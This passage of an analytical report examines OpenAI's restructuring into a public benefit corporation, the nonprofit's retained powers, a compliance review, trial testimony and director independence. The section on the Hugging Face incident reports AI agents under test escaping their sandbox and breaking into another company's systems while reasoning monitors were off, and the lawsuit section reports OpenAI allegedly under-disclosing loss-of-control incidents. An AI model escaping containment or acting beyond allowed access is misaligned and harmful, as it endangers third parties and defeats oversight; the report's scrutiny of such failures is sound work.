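The published figures do not show whether the nonprofit is better off than it was under the LLC, because OpenAI has not disclosed the final profit caps. The nonprofit is probably better off if OpenAI becomes an ordinary commercial success. But if AGI produces the extraordinary profits that the cap was meant for, the nonprofit's right to all profits above the cap could have been worth much more than what it has now.

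### How shareholders can remove directors

Shareholders other than the nonprofit can also remove PBC directors by a two-thirds vote, but they can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months.

Fried and Reiter read the certificate as excluding the nonprofit's shares from a vote to remove a director. At closing, the other shares were 74 per cent of the total, with Microsoft holding about 27 per cent and employees and other investors holding 47 per cent. On that reading, and assuming one vote per share, removing a director takes two-thirds of the 74 per cent, or just over 49 per cent of all shares. Employees and other investors could not reach that without Microsoft, and Microsoft would need the holders of nearly half of their shares to vote with it.

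A footnote in Not For Private Gain's November statement implies that the nonprofit's shares also count toward the two-thirds threshold. If so, shareholders acting against the nonprofit's wishes would need two-thirds of all shares, or 90 per cent of those the nonprofit does not own. Fried and Reiter's account of the clause is more specific and probably right.

On a board of seven, shareholders could remove two directors in a year, and the nonprofit could immediately replace them with people of its choice. Fried and Reiter conclude that this removal power has "little bite". Not For Private Gain took it more seriously, because shareholders could use it against directors they thought too focused on the mission. The threat of removal might influence a director who wanted to stay, but shareholders could not use the power to take control.

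### Who governs AGI

The nonprofit lost its right to govern AGI. The LLC's structure had allowed for the possibility that OpenAI would never sell AGI, if that was best for humanity, but the PBC can sell it like any other product.

Microsoft's licence used to exclude AGI, but under the deal that it and OpenAI announced with the restructuring, Microsoft too can commercialise AGI independently and keeps rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032, according to 80,000 Hours. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods end in 2030, or sooner if AGI is verified first, Fortune (2025) reported.

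The SSC could still halt an AGI system it considered dangerous. It has no obvious power to keep a safe one off the market on the grounds that the profits would go to private investors. Not For Private Gain called this "a poignant loss", but recognised that OpenAI would have found it hard to leave AGI with the nonprofit and sell shares to the public.

### Reactions to the outcome

In November 2025, Not For Private Gain called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the December plan but "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission". Whitmer told 80,000 Hours that it was harder to call the outcome a great deal compared with the LLC, and easy to call it a bad one "compared to what OpenAI should have been".

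The attorneys general were more positive. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said the concessions ensured that OpenAI would use charitable assets for their intended purpose and prioritise safety. Jennings told Delaware Public Media (2025) that the terms made safety and security the organisations' first priority, and added, "I'll file a lawsuit if I have to file a lawsuit". OpenAI called the result the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry.

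Public Citizen, which had wanted an independent charity to receive the nonprofit's assets, called the restructuring "impermissible" because it subordinated the nonprofit to the company. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that other critics also thought the California agreement had many gaps.

Fried and Reiter worry, conversely, that the nonprofit's directors may have too much power. They compare OpenAI with the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent board could overrule its owner, Unilever, to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the board announced it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute that followed, and gave the licensee what it needed to sell the ice cream indefinitely. The board had harmed investors and achieved the opposite of what it wanted.

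Fried and Reiter think something similar happened when OpenAI's board fired Altman in 2023, since Altman returned and several safety-minded researchers later left. They doubt that the current directors will try anything like it soon. Their argument supports having capable directors and a well-prepared board, but directors could hardly protect the public if investors could dismiss them for putting safety ahead of profit.

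### The letters' influence

OpenAI abandoned the December plan 18 days after the coalition sent its first letter, and credited civic leaders as well as the attorneys general. Whitmer told 80,000 Hours that public advocacy gave the officials "wind at their back" against a wealthy opponent. Whitmer has an interest in believing this, but it is plausible because the precedents were uncertain, and support from Nobel laureates and prominent law professors may have made it easier for the officials to hold out for better terms.

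However, both officials were working on the case long before the letters. Bonta said in October 2025 that the California investigation had lasted a year and a half, so it began around spring 2024. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, Jennings had focused from the start of the review on putting the mission first, keeping the nonprofit in control and treating it fairly in the deal. The department attributed OpenAI's change of plan to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, also acknowledged changing the plan in discussions with the two states.

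Public Citizen and the San Francisco Foundation's group had both pressed Bonta in letters before the coalition wrote to him. Not For Private Gain thanked the foundation's group and former OpenAI employees for improving the outcome.

Musk also put pressure on OpenAI, through a lawsuit and his bid for the nonprofit's assets. In February 2025, two months before the first letter, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit and suggested they could help fend off a hostile takeover. Musk's bid may therefore have done more than the coalition to secure the nonprofit's control of the PBC's board. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to settle, because SoftBank had reportedly made new funding conditional on replacing the LLC.

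The strongest evidence that the letters had influence is the rule that directors consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues. In mid-May, OpenAI's lawyers were still defending a structure in which directors balance the mission against other interests. By October, the certificate of incorporation contained a duty to the mission, as the coalition had asked, although the coalition wanted that duty to cover every decision. The narrower version is closer to the attorneys general's own September letter on safety, and nothing the attorneys general have published shows that they took the idea from the coalition.

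## Has the nonprofit used the powers it kept?

In November 2025, Not For Private Gain wrote that how OpenAI used its new structure might matter more than the legal terms, and named five indicators to watch over the following year. OpenAI has since clearly met one of them by adding an independent director with relevant expertise to the nonprofit's board. Outsiders can see much less progress on the other four.

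### The five indicators

Not For Private Gain called for people who sit on both boards to know at all times which one they were acting for. In July 2026, OpenAI added David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY to both boards, and nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors are now also PBC directors. By September, OpenAI had not explained how these directors manage conflicts between the two roles, or whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyers.

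The coalition also wanted a new director who was independent of the PBC and qualified to judge its safety decisions. On 9 September 2026 the nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, to its board. Christiano and Kolter are now the two directors who do not sit on the PBC's board, so the nonprofit has met the attorneys general's requirement about six weeks before the deadline.

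The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical website from October 2026, describes Christiano's appointment as more like a "PR move" than proactive governance. Its publisher is almost certainly EyesOnOpenAI, the coalition behind the San Francisco Foundation's petition, because the site quotes a letter to Bonta as its own, and EyesOnOpenAI (2026) announced that letter in May. The appointment did come seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed a serious security incident, but whatever OpenAI's motive, Christiano has the expertise that Not For Private Gain had asked for.

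The nonprofit still had no chief executive in September 2026. Not For Private Gain called for one who could help oversee the PBC's safety decisions and was independent of the PBC, which ruled out Altman. In March the nonprofit said it would recruit an executive director to oversee its grantmaking, according to WTOP, a Washington news station. That description does not include overseeing the PBC.

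The coalition's fourth indicator was whether the SSC would get full-time staff and outside experts. The coalition thought part-time directors could not realistically supervise a company with thousands of employees by themselves, and Whitmer told 80,000 Hours that the committee should hire its own management. The nonprofit announced its first full-time hires in March 2026, but they work on grantmaking and general operations. For example, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba leads its AI resilience programme. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC.

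In September 2026, the coalition was still asking OpenAI to publish its plans for carrying out the stop-and-assist commitment and the documents that define the SSC's powers. If the reporting year runs from the restructuring, the PBC's first annual report on its progress towards the mission was due around late October. OpenAI had not published it by September and does not appear to have done so since.

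### The September 2026 review

In September 2026, five people from LASST and Encode AI, writing as Not For Private Gain, rated OpenAI's compliance with 20 commitments in the restructuring agreements.

| Rating | Number | Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | California headquarters; Class N stock; an unchanged mission shared by both organisations; publishing the Charter; the SSC's power to halt releases |
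| Presumed compliant | 8 | Nonprofit directors' duties; charitable assets in California; the nonprofit's approval of major changes; the SSC's approval right; the SSC chair's separate role; meetings with the attorneys general; 21 days' notice; annual training |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers and others |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | The mission-only rule for safety and security; resources for the nonprofit; a majority of independent directors on the PBC's board |
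| Uncertain | 1 | Governance policies and independent board committees |
| Not yet due | 2 | A second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board; the annual report |

Christiano's appointment came after the review and fulfilled one of the two commitments that were not yet due. The reviewers credited OpenAI with several new protections for teenagers but noted that Florida's attorney general and others had sued over whether such measures were adequate.

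"Presumed compliant" means only that the reviewers saw no sign of a breach. The public cannot check, for instance, whether senior staff attend the required meetings with the attorneys general, and the contract that gives the SSC its approval right is still secret. The eight "presumed compliant" ratings are therefore weak evidence of OpenAI's conduct. Most of the five "compliant" ratings are more reliable because they concern things anyone can check, such as where OpenAI has its headquarters and whether the Charter is on its website.

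One of those five, the commitment to keep the mission, is open to some dispute. Not For Private Gain rated it as met, but EyesOnOpenAI's site criticises OpenAI for dropping explicit references to safety from its mission statement during the restructuring. Not For Private Gain seems right about the legal purpose, because the purpose in the nonprofit's 2020 certificate did not mention safety either.

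### Kolter's testimony and *Musk v. Altman*

The best public evidence that the nonprofit has used its powers comes from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, *Musk v. Altman*, which went to trial in a federal court in California in 2026. Kolter testified in May that the SSC had twice formally requested delays to models, and that its requests for more information before its final review had delayed models many other times. He said OpenAI had not pushed back.

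This is some evidence against the claim in *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque 2026) that leading AI companies, whatever their structure, resolve any conflict between mission and money "in favor of financial interest". Delaying a release usually costs a company something. But the public does not know which models the SSC delayed, when, or for how long. Some of the delays may have happened before the restructuring, since the committee already existed. The lack of pushback could mean that OpenAI's managers respect the committee, or that the committee has not yet asked for anything very costly.

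Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave a less encouraging account of the nonprofit at the same trial. Asked about staff for safety research, he said the PBC "does AI research and ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain objected that this left out the nonprofit's duty to oversee the PBC. Taylor may only have meant that the nonprofit does no research, but the people it has hired do fit a grantmaking organization.

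*Musk v. Altman* has not changed OpenAI's structure so far. In September 2026, four months after Kolter and Taylor testified, the nonprofit still held its Class N stock and the PBC had not amended its certificate of incorporation.

### Are most of the PBC's directors independent?

Altman is the only PBC director who is an employee or manager of OpenAI. However, Not For Private Gain counted six of the PBC's nine directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Altman has invested in companies that supply OpenAI or work with it. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, a major customer. Vélez and Vince also run companies that buy from OpenAI, and Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres.

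Three of the nine directors are independent if all these ties count, and eight are if only employment counts. The attorneys general's test falls between these two standards, and the PBC's board decides how to apply it.

The trial revealed more of the directors' interests. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo personally held shares in Cerebras, a chip company with which OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract about two months after the restructuring. D'Angelo was also on the SSC when the restructuring closed.

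There is strong public evidence of the directors' ties to OpenAI's business, but it does not show how the board judged those ties. To prove a breach, an attorney general would probably have to show that the board could not reasonably have found a majority of its members independent.

### Does the nonprofit have enough resources?

The reviewers also doubted whether the PBC gives the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs. They pointed to the lack of a chief executive and of any visible oversight staff. This is weaker evidence, because OpenAI might lend the SSC a few analysts without announcing it, and the agreement governing this support is not public.

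It is also unclear who would be at fault. The nonprofit's board has the final say on what it reasonably needs. If the board asked for oversight staff and the PBC refused, the PBC broke its commitment. But if the board never asked, the PBC may have complied, and the nonprofit has neglected a power the attorneys general secured for it.

### The Hugging Face incident

The third doubt was about the mission-only rule for safety and security decisions. It arose mainly from a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

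Not For Private Gain argued that OpenAI could have foreseen and avoided this. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched the server and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later. It later acknowledged that its tools for monitoring models' reasoning were not running on the tests involved.

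These facts point to poor safety management, but they do not show that the directors put profit ahead of the mission. Employees seem to have made the decisions, and nothing public shows that the directors knew about them. People who care only about the mission can also misjudge a risk. The commitment also requires only that the certificate of incorporation contain the mission-only rule, which it does. If directors ignored the rule, they would violate the certificate, but not necessarily this term of the restructuring agreements.

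The incident is a better test of the SSC, which is responsible for overseeing how the PBC develops models as well as how it releases them. The power to halt a release was of little use here because the harm came from unreleased models. Not For Private Gain could not tell whether the committee was involved in the decisions before the attack, or whether OpenAI had told it about earlier failures to contain its agents. If the SSC did not know, OpenAI's reporting to it was inadequate. If it did know, it either let the tests continue or failed to stop them.

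OpenAI said in July that the SSC would oversee its investigation into the attack. In August, it wrote that its largest planned run of one type of training was on hold while smaller-scale training and testing continued. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose what the SSC had done in response to such incidents, including whether it had required any safety measures.

The reviewers also criticised the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for deciding when a model is safe to release. OpenAI had promised to review it at least once a year, but in September 2026 the current version still dated from April 2025. It therefore did not reflect the new structure or the SSC's agreed power to stop a release. OpenAI said in August that it would update the policy. In May it had published a separate framework to comply with Californian and European rules. The reviewers considered this one weaker,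 partly because it largely covers models in external use. The Hugging Face incident, however, began in internal testing.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued both the nonprofit and the PBC over the incident. The suit does not appear to rely on the restructuring agreements. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two legal claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, which the state could bring against a company with no charitable purpose. Bonta argues that AI developers, "like any business", have to operate safely and lawfully.

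This approach has practical advantages for Bonta. A case about the mission-only rule would require evidence of what the directors considered, whereas the unfair competition claim concerns what OpenAI did and told the public. Bonta can also seek a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation and court orders to change OpenAI's practices. The California memorandum preserved the attorney general's other rights, so suing on these grounds does not prevent a later case about the agreements.

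The suit still offers some evidence of how well the agreements have worked. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports allegations that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation and answering subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted documents. If that is true, the state's regular meetings with senior PBC staff have not given it the information it needs.

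### LASST's own lawsuit

LASST has also turned to the courts. Whitmer is counsel in an unfair-competition suit of 12 November 2026 against five AI developers, including OpenAI.

The new suit has a very different legal basis from the 2025 letters. The letters relied on charity law, which the writers could not enforce themselves. The suit relies on unfair competition law, which governs how businesses behave whether or not a charity controls them, so it can also reach OpenAI's competitors. For the same reason, the suit is not a natural way to restore the powers that the nonprofit lost in the restructuring.

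### What a public offering would change

AP (2026) reported in June that OpenAI had filed preliminary paperwork to go public. OpenAI's finance chief told employees in August that this would happen in 2027 or sooner.

Selling ordinary shares to the public would not by itself weaken the Class N stock. For comparison, OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. If it issued new shares for the whole amount, the nonprofit's stake fell from 26 to about 22 per cent, but its power to choose the PBC's directors stayed the same.

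The danger is that OpenAI might change the share classes to attract investors. The nonprofit would have to approve any change that weakened its Class N rights, but nearly all of the people deciding would also be directors of the company seeking the change. The required notice would at least let the attorneys general challenge the change beforehand.

The SSC's rights are harder to assess because they depend partly on the unpublished contract between the nonprofit and the PBC. The restructuring agreements should still guarantee the committee's veto after an offering, but outsiders might not know if the two organisations narrowed the veto's scope. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that both the Class N powers and the SSC's contractual rights will survive.

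Public investors could also make the veto harder to use, since halting a major release might sharply lower the share price. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*, describe the nonprofit's control as a risk investors need to understand. Their coalition, EyesOnOpenAI, has asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of public companies, to make OpenAI fully disclose its governance risks before it sells shares.
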